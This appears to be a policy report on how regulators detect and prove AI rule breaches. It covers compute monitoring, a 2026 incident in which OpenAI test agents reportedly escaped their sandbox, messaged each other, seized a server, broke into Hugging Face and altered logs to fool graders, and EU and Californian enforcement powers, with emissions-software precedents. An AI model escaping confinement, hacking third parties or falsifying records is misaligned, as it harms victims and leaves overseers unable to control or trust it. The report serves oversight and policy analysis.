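Large training runs leave physical traces even if no one reports them. Training a model with 10^26 operations on 20,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, takes about 145 days. With 100,000 chips, it takes about 29 days. The assumed speed is roughly 40 percent of the peak of Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, because chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for one another.

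A company cannot easily hide that much equipment. Twenty thousand such chips cost more than $500 million, and 100,000 of them, with their cooling, draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a sizeable city. The chip maker, the electricity company and the local planning office all know about the site. Training also has a recognisable pattern of power use, because thousands of chips compute and pause together, while the load from customers' requests rises and falls with the time of day.

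These signs make it easier to identify companies that could carry out a large run than to detect the run itself. A company with a million H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about three days, in buildings that officials already knew about and that were already drawing power. Developers can also spread one run over several sites. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models showed that a company can now advance the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations.

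Smaller training jobs leave almost no trace. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on new data, might take 10^21 operations. Anyone can rent 64 chips and do that in 11 hours. In a company that owns 100,000 chips, those 64 are less than 0.1% of the total. Yet researchers have repeatedly shown that a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests.

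An ordinary code change uses even less computing power. An engineer can open a network connection on a test machine by editing one line, which an electricity meter cannot register. Tests of finished models are also hard to distinguish from customer use, because the chips do the same work in both. Monitoring computing use could not have revealed the July escape, which happened during a test, not a training run.

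### Verifying a training run

Researchers have studied how an inspector could check what a company's chips were doing without exposing its secrets. Yonadav Shavit set out an influential design in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would pick some chips at random, match their fingerprints to a declared run, and repeat short stretches of the training to see whether they produced the recorded result. Officials would also track chip sales to stop anyone building up a hidden stock.

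Random checks work well against large violations. If a forbidden run occupies 10 percent of a company's chips, an inspector who examines 44 chips at random has a 99 percent chance of picking at least one that took part. If the run occupies 0.1 percent, the inspector has to examine about 4,600 for the same chance. The design also needs chips whose owners cannot tamper with the fingerprint software, and a way to stop a developer from forging the record of a run that never took place.

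Later work assumes that any single method will fail. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study for the research institute RAND, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They caution that engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology. To catch smaller training runs, a 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would require governments to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, an amount that many universities and ordinary businesses own.

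The audited job logs that Dean and Larsen propose are much quicker to introduce because they need no special hardware, but they depend on the company's cooperation. Even with the 6 percent error that the pair hope to reach, a company with 100,000 H100s could hide enough chips to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about seven weeks. These methods also measure only how much a company trains, so an inspector could confirm every declared run without learning whether the test machines were secure.

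### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents on machines that were supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents went looking for the test answers and broke into Hugging Face to get them. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, but a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

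| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents on an internal server, and others soon join in. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet. Around this time an internal team notices both the messages and some of the forbidden access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to the hacking test and decide that the test can continue. |
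| 5 July | After the server fails, staff find that agents have taken administrator-level control of it, and shut it down. |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI tells the maker of the server software about a flaw. Tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. |
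| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the break-in affected its own data. |
| 19 July | Another alarm sounds at OpenAI, and staff begin stopping the test about five and a half hours later. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

Hugging Face detected the intruder and stopped it on its own, days before OpenAI linked its models to the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The technical report shows that this refers to the alarm of 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and that staff did not at first connect the alarm with the break-in. They were sure only after comparing notes with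 Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found in its agents' files.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The alarm led staff to the right test and to the agents' messages. But agents in a hacking test are expected to behave like hackers, so a real escape is easy to mistake for part of the exercise. The information was also scattered. One team had seen the messages in May, but the leaders responsible for incidents still did not grasp their significance in early July. OpenAI's chronology lists no alarm between 8 and 19 July, the period that includes the attack.

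Much of the evidence was already in OpenAI's records. Its models write out their reasoning as they work, and when staff later examined that text from millions of runs, they found that cheating had increased during the training that led to the incident. OpenAI also offers customers a second model that reviews an agent's risky actions before they take effect. It had not used this reviewer on the test, but its early experiments suggest the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

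OpenAI told European officials about the incident before it told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, and a spokesperson said the company had also been in touch with law enforcement. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the incident reportable under European law but doubt that the next one will be, partly because the Act exempts testing. A Commission official has argued that the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market.

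California received no mandatory report. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. One reason, according to KQED, is that the law excludes safety evaluations. Arnold and Llerena read that exclusion more narrowly, because the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. In July they thought the case for deception was uncertain because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI reported in August that the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to fool the automated graders, which partly answers that question. The state had announced its conclusion 16 days before that report. The hardest condition to meet is still a material increase in catastrophic risk, which no court has interpreted.

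If the law had covered the incident, the reporting deadline would have depended on when OpenAI "discovered" it. If that was 27 June, a 48-hour deadline would have required a report to the state by 29 June, 12 days before the break-in, while the 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. If it was 20 July, even a 48-hour report could have arrived a day after the public announcement. A legislature that wants early warning could count the deadline from the first alarm that staff trace to an agent outside its permitted area, even if they don't understand it yet.

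The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, goes further than these facts. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs of escape, broke its own policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It also says OpenAI claimed to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it, which does not match the sequence of events in the technical report. No court has ruled on any of this.

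No independent investigator has settled what OpenAI should have noticed. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May, and that the two groups agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated the incident.

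The complaint's most important allegation for detection is that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, victims, outside researchers and the company's own announcements have revealed only a small share of these events. The state obtained the figure by questioning the company and alleges that OpenAI has refused to give details of the full set.

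## Obtaining access to code, models and records

The evidence of a breach is usually on the developer's own machines, in test logs, staff messages, the software that should have confined an agent, and the model itself. A company can publish a long report on an incident and still withhold all of this. An enforcer therefore needs a legal power to demand the evidence and a penalty for refusal. The EU has a detailed procedure for this. California relies on its attorney general's ordinary subpoena power, and its governor wants to add private inspectors who work inside the companies.

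### The European procedure

The Commission may start with a "structured dialogue" with the provider and then send a formal request for documents or information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. According to Mondaq, the provider must produce whatever is necessary to show that it meets its duties, and risks a fine if it ignores the request or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

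A large provider that withholds its records can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, the same maximum as for breaking the safety rules. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million. If the fine for refusing were much smaller, a company that had broken the rules could save money by withholding the evidence. Companies still have some incentive to hide evidence, because one that hands over damaging logs may have to pay a fine and also change its software, while one that refuses may only have to pay, unless the Commission can prove the breach some other way.

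The Commission sent its first requests in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU procedure, that phrase can mean a request that a company may leave unanswered, risking a fine only if it gives a misleading reply, whereas it must answer a request that the Commission makes by formal decision. Mondaq describes this distinction for requests about AI systems but treats requests to model providers as binding. Nobody has had to settle whether the August requests were binding, because the companies asked about safety replied.

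These requests concerned the companies' safeguards, their use of outside experts to test models, and their monitoring of models after release. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second, more specific set. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission also asked how the companies had since changed their security practices, and about reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

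Virkkunen said that the Commission had received individual incident reports but they gave no overall picture, that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The main weakness of an information request is that a company that has never searched its logs can truthfully answer that it knows of no other incidents.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a model itself if the answers to its questions are insufficient to judge whether the provider complies. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. This second ground doesn't depend on earlier questions, so in a dangerous case the Commission could evaluate the model without questioning the provider first. In either case,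 it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and give the provider its reasons, a deadline and a warning about fines.

### How deep the access goes

The Act mentions only access through an API, the interface that lets one program send requests to another, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, explicitly lets the Commission demand source code, model weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. Its evaluators may also inspect and modify the state of the system while they interact with it, for example to see what instructions the model has received besides their own. Access can extend to every level that the provider grants its own employees.

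The decision demanding access must specify the technical means, the components and the time limit. It can also set a minimum speed, which matters because a company could frustrate an evaluation by answering slowly. If a test has 10,000 tasks and an agent needs 200 calls to the model for each, the two million calls would take 23 days at one call a second, but less than six hours at 100 calls a second. The regulation also forbids any other constraint that materially impedes an appropriate evaluation.

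The Commission can also require the provider to stop logging the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. If the provider could read the evaluators' prompts, it could work out what they suspected and train the model to pass the same test next time. But providers also use access logs to find out who copied their weights. With logging off, neither side has an independent record if someone steals the model during an inspection, or if the two later disagree about what the evaluators did. The Commission could reduce this risk by keeping its own sealed log, but the regulation does not require one.

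The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It can choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. In judging independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier appointments by the Commission, and any contract with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert. If they did, many of the best-qualified people would be excluded, since few groups can test the most advanced models and most of those have worked with the companies that make them. Experts must declare their interests and protect what they learn, and the provider can object to an appointment, giving reasons.

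### Gaps in the European powers

The Commission cannot use these provisions to enter a model developer's offices, but it does have that power over some AI systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, brought stronger enforcement tools, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Mondaq describes one of them, Article 75a, which lets the AI Office inspect premises and interview people when it investigates systems within its exclusive competence. Those include systems that a company builds on its own model. Officials might therefore enter a company's offices when investigating its chatbot, but not when investigating the model behind it.

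It is also unclear which models the Commission can demand. The evaluation power covers only a "general-purpose AI model", and the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face may fall outside the Act's definition. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts question how far the powers extend to such cases. Even if the Commission is right that the Act applies once an escape affects the EU market, officials could demand a research model only after it had escaped.

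Foreign governments can also obstruct access. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export-control orders, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. It would be awkward to fine a company whose own government had forbidden the transfer.

The AI Office has about 125 employees for all its work. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what providers tell it, and has been in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Commission has announced no decision under Article 92 so far. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups and researchers urged EU leaders to move from information requests to evaluations, because the most demanding duties still rely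 on providers' own declarations.

### California's subpoena to OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony, around the end of that month. His press release, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), describes the subpoena's subject as cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models, which is much wider than one break-in. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

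Alabama's subpoena shows in more detail what a state may ask for. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) defined "OpenAI" to include its affiliates, officers and employees, so that the company could not answer for only one legal entity. Alabama made sixteen requests, including one for the names of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Such a list would help investigators find the best witnesses, but it would also give OpenAI's managers a reason to compile a list of critics, and some employees who had raised concerns in confidence might regret doing so.

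Before issuing a subpoena, an enforcer has to make sure the evidence is preserved, because companies routinely delete old logs to save space. In early August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, a group of state attorneys general (2026) asked it to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data. A company that destroys records after such a request risks sanctions in a later lawsuit, and a judge may let the jury assume the records were unfavorable to the company.

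By 16 November, less than seven weeks after the subpoena, California Attorney General Bonta had sued. He says in the complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. If that description is accurate, the state received almost no internal records, such as logs, alarms or staff discussions.

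OpenAI disputes that it was obstructive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. He also pointed to a detailed technical report and a separate independent report that OpenAI had commissioned and published, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. In these statements he did not address how many documents the state received or what kind, so both sides could be right about the facts they mention. OpenAI has published an unusual amount about the incident, but it chose what to publish, and checking whether a report is complete requires the logs behind it.

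If a company does not fully comply with a subpoena from the attorney general, the state has to ask a superior court to order compliance. The company can argue that the demand is too broad, and it is in contempt only if it disobeys the court's order. A lawsuit gives the state stronger powers, because each party in a civil case can demand documents, question witnesses under oath and inspect the other's property and data. A judge can punish a party that refuses by treating disputed facts as proved. OpenAI can still withhold its lawyers' advice, but sending a server log to a lawyer does not make the log confidential.

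The Commission's procedure is better designed for examining a model because it explicitly covers weights and infrastructure and regulates who may handle them. California's suit has gone further in practice, and it covers tests of unreleased models without any argument over the definition of a general-purpose model.

### Verifiers with standing access

Both procedures start after an enforcer becomes suspicious. A verifier working inside the company all year could examine records before an incident, when they are complete and nobody has a reason to hide them.

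In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that prepare for this, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems and models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Neither law requires developers to admit these inspectors, but the November recommendations would make the inspections compulsory.

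California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedures for verification organisations, and until 1 December 2027 to begin carrying out the other law. The order also asked experts to study whether large developers should have to host verifiers in their laboratories for periodic audits, and whether verifiers should check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must file. Even if the legislature adopted all these measures in its first weeks, no verifier could apply under published criteria much before May. Wiblin thinks AI systems might be able to do nearly all the work of building their successors as early as next summer.

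The AI Office is considering the same idea. In late November it invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists records they might see, including logs of internal use, monitoring systems, incident records and notice of new training methods. It also raises the question of what the evaluators may publish. One suggestion is that a report should indicate what the company redacted and whether the missing material affects the conclusions. Without a rule of this kind, a contract could prevent a verifier who finds a serious breach from telling the enforcer.

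The worry is that auditors depend on the companies they audit. A METR employee's remark to state senators about "soft pressure" concerned access as much as money, because a developer that invites an auditor can also stop inviting it. The developer can also set the scope, as OpenAI did when it limited METR and Redwood Research to a period of less than three weeks. A legal right of entry would remove that pressure. The California panel also recommends that the state license auditors and be able to revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise, according to CalMatters.

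The best evidence on how to fix the rest comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had technicians repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

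The Californian panel's idea that officials should assign evaluations matches only part of that reform. Companies would apparently still pay the fees, since the panel also proposes a surcharge on those fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. Repeating the measurements would also be harder. A technician can remeasure a chimney in an afternoon, but a second evaluation team would need the same access to the same model, and there are few teams to choose from.

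### Trade secrets and forced disclosure

Wiblin thinks a court challenge is a greater risk to California's plan than Congress. Companies most readily object that their code, weights and training methods are trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

A trade secret keeps its legal protection when a developer gives it to an official who must keep it confidential, but loses that protection when it is published. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government might owe a pesticide maker compensation for revealing test data it had promised to keep secret. It owed nothing for data the company had submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure. California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but requires them to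 keep the unredacted text for five years, and the attorney general can demand it. Federal law also protects individuals who give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

Under the EU regulation, the Commission may disclose business secrets that it obtains for formal proceedings only under set safeguards. It may require a company to justify each confidentiality claim and provide a redacted version, and may treat the information as public if the company fails to do so. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has a week to object.

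Security is a stronger objection to sharing a model than legal secrecy. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it, so every copy a regulator holds is another target for spies. An enforcer can avoid most of this risk by examining the model on the company's own machines. Patent courts have long handled source code in a similar way. The model protective order of the federal court in northern California provides for review on a secured computer in a locked room, without a network connection, and limits how much the other side may print.

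Elon Musk's company xAI has brought the clearest test of a disclosure duty so far. AB 2013, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, forced it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and was too vague. In March 2026 a federal district judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had described in general terms why datasets can be valuable, but had not shown that its own datasets or cleaning methods differed from its competitors'. He also found that xAI was unlikely, on the record so far, to win on free speech.

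The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, and a summary of training data is much less sensitive than source code or weights. But AB 2013 requires publication, which is more intrusive than confidential disclosure, and the judge declined to block it because the company had not identified a particular secret. A developer would probably find it at least as hard to resist a confidential demand with a general claim of secrecy.

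Companies have a stronger free-speech argument when the state makes them write something new. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not require social media companies to report how they defined hate speech and misinformation, because that compelled them to express opinions on controversial subjects. A subpoena for existing logs does not raise this problem, but requiring a company to publish its judgement of how dangerous its model is might, although that judgement concerns technical risk rather than a political dispute.

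### Warrants and inspections

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace-safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a business that refused them. Such a warrant is easier to get than one in a criminal case, because inspectors need not suspect the company of a breach if they chose it under a neutral plan, such as one that covers every large developer once a year.

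Courts have allowed inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and the sale of firearms. AI developers would argue that their industry has no comparable history of regulation, and in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court refused to treat hotels as closely regulated. It struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because a hotel that refused could be penalized without a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand. A law that put verifiers in laboratories would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it gave developers a quick hearing over disputed demands. Private verifiers would raise the same issue, since courts can treat a search that the government requires a private party to carry out as the government's own.

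The constitutional test for a subpoena is lighter. The demand must fall within the agency's authority, be reasonably specific and concern relevant information. Corporations also have no right against self-incrimination in American law, so OpenAI cannot withhold a log on the ground that it would prove a breach. European law protects companies slightly more. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may compel a company to hand over documents and state facts, but not to admit the infringement. By analogy, the Commission could require OpenAI to give the time of every alarm, but probably not to say whether it had broken the Act.

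### Source code in trade agreements

Trade agreements contain a more specific barrier. Article 19.16 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) bars each country from requiring access to source code owned by a person of another member country, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. Software companies sought such provisions because some governments, particularly China's, had asked foreign firms to reveal their code as a condition of entering the market.

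The next paragraph of the article preserves most of what an enforcer needs. It lets a regulator or court require a company to make its source code available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. A Canadian regulator could therefore demand OpenAI's code after an incident, but it would have trouble justifying a rule that every American developer deposit its code before launch. Access for a permanent verifier is a less clear case, particularly because a private verification organisation may not count as a "regulatory body".

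The article does little to restrain California. It protects software owned by persons of another member country, so it does not protect an American developer from an American state. The US statute that implements the agreement also lets only the federal government sue to strike down a state law for conflicting with the agreement. The EU is not a party to the agreement. The article may not cover model weights, since programmers do not write them. An enforcer who wanted only to test a model, without seeing its source code, could make a good case that no source-code clause applied.

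## Showing that software breaks the rule

An enforcer that has the code, the model or the logs must still prove a breach, either to a judge or in a decision that a judge may later review. The kind of evidence it needs depends largely on whether the law sets a design, performance or process rule.

### Four kinds of evidence

Source code is the best evidence that a feature exists, because a reviewer can point to the lines that switch off a safeguard and to the conditions under which they run. But reading code is slow, and because of Rice's theorem no tool can answer every question about what every program does. The reviewer also has to confirm that the company built its product from the code it handed over, usually by recompiling that code and comparing the result with a customer's copy.

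Testers can also check software from outside by giving it inputs and recording what it does. This suits a performance rule and doesn't need the company's cooperation, but it seldom reveals why the software broke the rule. For example, measuring high emissions from a car on the road doesn't show whether the cause is cheating software or a faulty valve.

A tester with internal access can create conditions that would be rare in ordinary use, for example by corrupting a value in memory, turning off a filter or retraining a model. Such a test can show that the software is able to break the rule, but a defendant will point out that it doesn't show the software ever did so in a customer's hands.

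Test logs, staff messages and change histories are the usual evidence of whether a developer followed a process rule, because they show what people did and knew, and when. Programmers normally keep code in a version-control system, which records who changed each line. Git, the most widely used, gives every saved version an identifier calculated from its contents and the previous version's identifier. Rewriting an old version changes all the later identifiers, so an inspector who had noted a recent identifier would notice. Ordinary logs have no such protection unless engineers add it, and OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to alter theirs.

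### Volkswagen's emissions software

American regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, where a driver followed a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's diesels passed. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University about $69,000 to find out how such cars behaved on ordinary roads, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

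For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them over five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third met the limit except on a hilly route. The first two cars, both Volkswagens, had passed the official test cycle in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), emitting about half the permitted amount or less. Cold engines could not explain the gap, because the engineers had warmed up the cars before the road tests.

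Thompson and colleagues drew no conclusions beyond the three cars and accused nobody of cheating. Their data showed a discrepancy but not its cause. CARB and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then spent more than a year asking Volkswagen for an explanation. According to the statement of facts in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which Volkswagen accepted in 2017, managers chose to hide the cheating software while appearing to cooperate. In October 2014, Volkswagen staff gave CARB false reasons for the results, including driving patterns.

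The regulators made progress once they threatened not to certify the 2016 models, which Volkswagen could not sell without a certificate. In August 2015 an employee ignored a script that managers had approved and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers than on the road. The company admitted the deception two weeks later. The regulators did not have to find the code themselves, because they could withhold certification until Volkswagen gave a satisfactory answer.

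Volkswagen's own records proved intent. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the function was "pure" cycle-beating and that they could not use it in that form for the American project. That November a manager told staff to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught. In 2015 employees destroyed documents when they learned that an order to preserve them was coming. Volkswagen recovered many of the files, and the destruction led to a separate charge of obstructing justice.

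*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) later showed how an investigator could have found the software directly. The researchers studied the engine computer that Bosch made for Volkswagen. They had no source code, so they worked from firmware images, which are copies of the machine code stored in the computer. They got these from car-tuning enthusiasts and Volkswagen's portal for repair shops, and used Bosch documents that tuners had shared to help interpret the code.

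The check, which Bosch's documents called the "acoustic condition", relied on the test's predictability. On the main American cycle, a car covers 17.77 km in 1,877 seconds, at speeds fixed in advance. The software stored two curves for each test, giving the shortest and longest distance a car should have covered at each moment. While the real distance stayed between the two curves for any test, the emission controls worked properly. Once it fell outside every pair of curves, the software switched to a dirtier mode.

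Contag and colleagues wrote a program, CurveDiff, that searched the machine code for this pattern, in which the code looks up the same time on two different curves and compares both results with the same distance. It also matched the curves against published test cycles. The team ran it on 963 images and completed the analysis of 924, at an average of under two minutes each. It flagged 406 of these, or 44 percent, as containing a potential cheating device. The researchers took whatever images they could find, so the 44 percent is not an estimate for Volkswagen's whole fleet.

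In 73 of the flagged images, the curves had settings that no journey could match, so the code was present but inactive. For 247 images, the team confirmed automatically that the check changed the settings for exhaust recirculation, one of the main controls on nitrogen oxides. An enforcer would need this confirmation, since a forbidden function that never affects the engine might not break the rule.

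CurveDiff also finds only tricks similar to Volkswagen's. By reading the code of a Fiat 500X, the team discovered a simpler device that CurveDiff could not have detected. It stopped part of the exhaust treatment about 27 minutes after the engine started, when a standard test would normally be over. A company can also change its software while officials investigate. Software images apparently released in December 2014, when CARB was already asking questions, had a new check on whether the steering wheel was turning, since a car tested on rollers isn't steered.

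Enough outside tests can support an inference about the cause of high emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) set emissions thresholds above which a cheating device was likely or almost certain, and applied them to about 1,400 tests by government authorities on European diesels. At least 77 percent of the results in its various comparisons were suspicious. A regulator could use such figures to choose whose firmware to examine.

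### Toyota's throttle software

In the 2002 model year Toyota began replacing the mechanical link between the Camry's accelerator pedal and throttle with sensors, a motor and software. Some drivers reported that their cars had accelerated on their own. In 2010 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked NASA engineers to find out whether the electronics could be the cause.

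In 2011, NASA reported that its engineers had examined more than 280,000 lines of code and found no path that would open the throttle wide without the driver's action. They described two hypothetical failures that could do so without leaving an error code: two precisely matched electrical faults in the pedal sensors, and a software malfunction in the main processor that the monitoring system missed. They judged neither a likely cause of the reports, but wrote that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system". The Transportation Secretary, Ray LaHood, dropped that caution and declared that there was no electronic cause, "Period," according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*.

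In September 2007, Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry crashed in Oklahoma, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. In *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013), a jury blamed the car's software. According to a post by the plaintiffs' expert Michael Barr, which Benjaminson (2014) reproduces, the jury awarded $1.5 million for each victim and found that Toyota had shown "reckless disregard". Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

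Part of the technical dispute concerned the stack, an area of memory where a running program keeps temporary data. If the stack overflows, it overwrites whatever is stored next to it. Toyota's analysis tool calculated that the throttle computer would use at most 1,688 of its 4,096 bytes of stack, or 41 percent. But the tool could not handle recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions, and Toyota's code used recursion in three places. Dunn reported in *Toyota's killer firmware* that Barr's team put the figure at about 94 percent before counting recursion, which left roughly 250 bytes for it.

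The experts also disagreed about what corrupted memory would do. The NASA engineers thought that a stuck program would very probably trigger the watchdog, a timer that restarts the computer when the software stops responding. Barr testified that one part of the software, which he called Task X, could stop while the rest kept running, and that the watchdog would not then restart the computer. Task X set the throttle angle and also ran some of the checks meant to catch a throttle fault. When testers stopped the task in a Camry with its cruise control set to 68 miles an hour, the car accelerated for 30 seconds, passing 90, and no fail-safe acted during that time.

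This kind of failure leaves no record, so nobody could show that Task X had stopped running in Bookout's car. The plaintiffs relied on physical evidence to link the software to the crash. Slides by their other software expert, Koopman (2014), cite 150 feet of skid marks, which implied that the throttle was open while Bookout braked.

### Why the two reviews ended differently

The software appendix to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* shows how limited the first review was. The engineers had four months and worked in offices that Toyota controlled. They could not take the code away, and they concentrated on one engine version. They traced one recursive function and left the others unanalysed. When time ran out, they were still checking a version of the full program that could run on their own test system.

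NASA's engineers may also have been wrong about the hardware. The plaintiffs' experts said that NASA had believed the 2005 Camry's memory could detect and correct its own errors. *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, a mailing-list summary of Barr's testimony, notes that it could not. An engineer who thinks the hardware repairs corrupted values has less reason to study what happens when they aren't repaired.

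NASA and the jury were also answering different questions. NASA looked for a cause of many reports and wanted physical evidence before naming one. Jurors had to decide whether a defect had probably caused a single crash, and they could not return a verdict of "not found". Their verdict is therefore compatible with most of what the NASA engineers wrote, though not with LaHood's summary.

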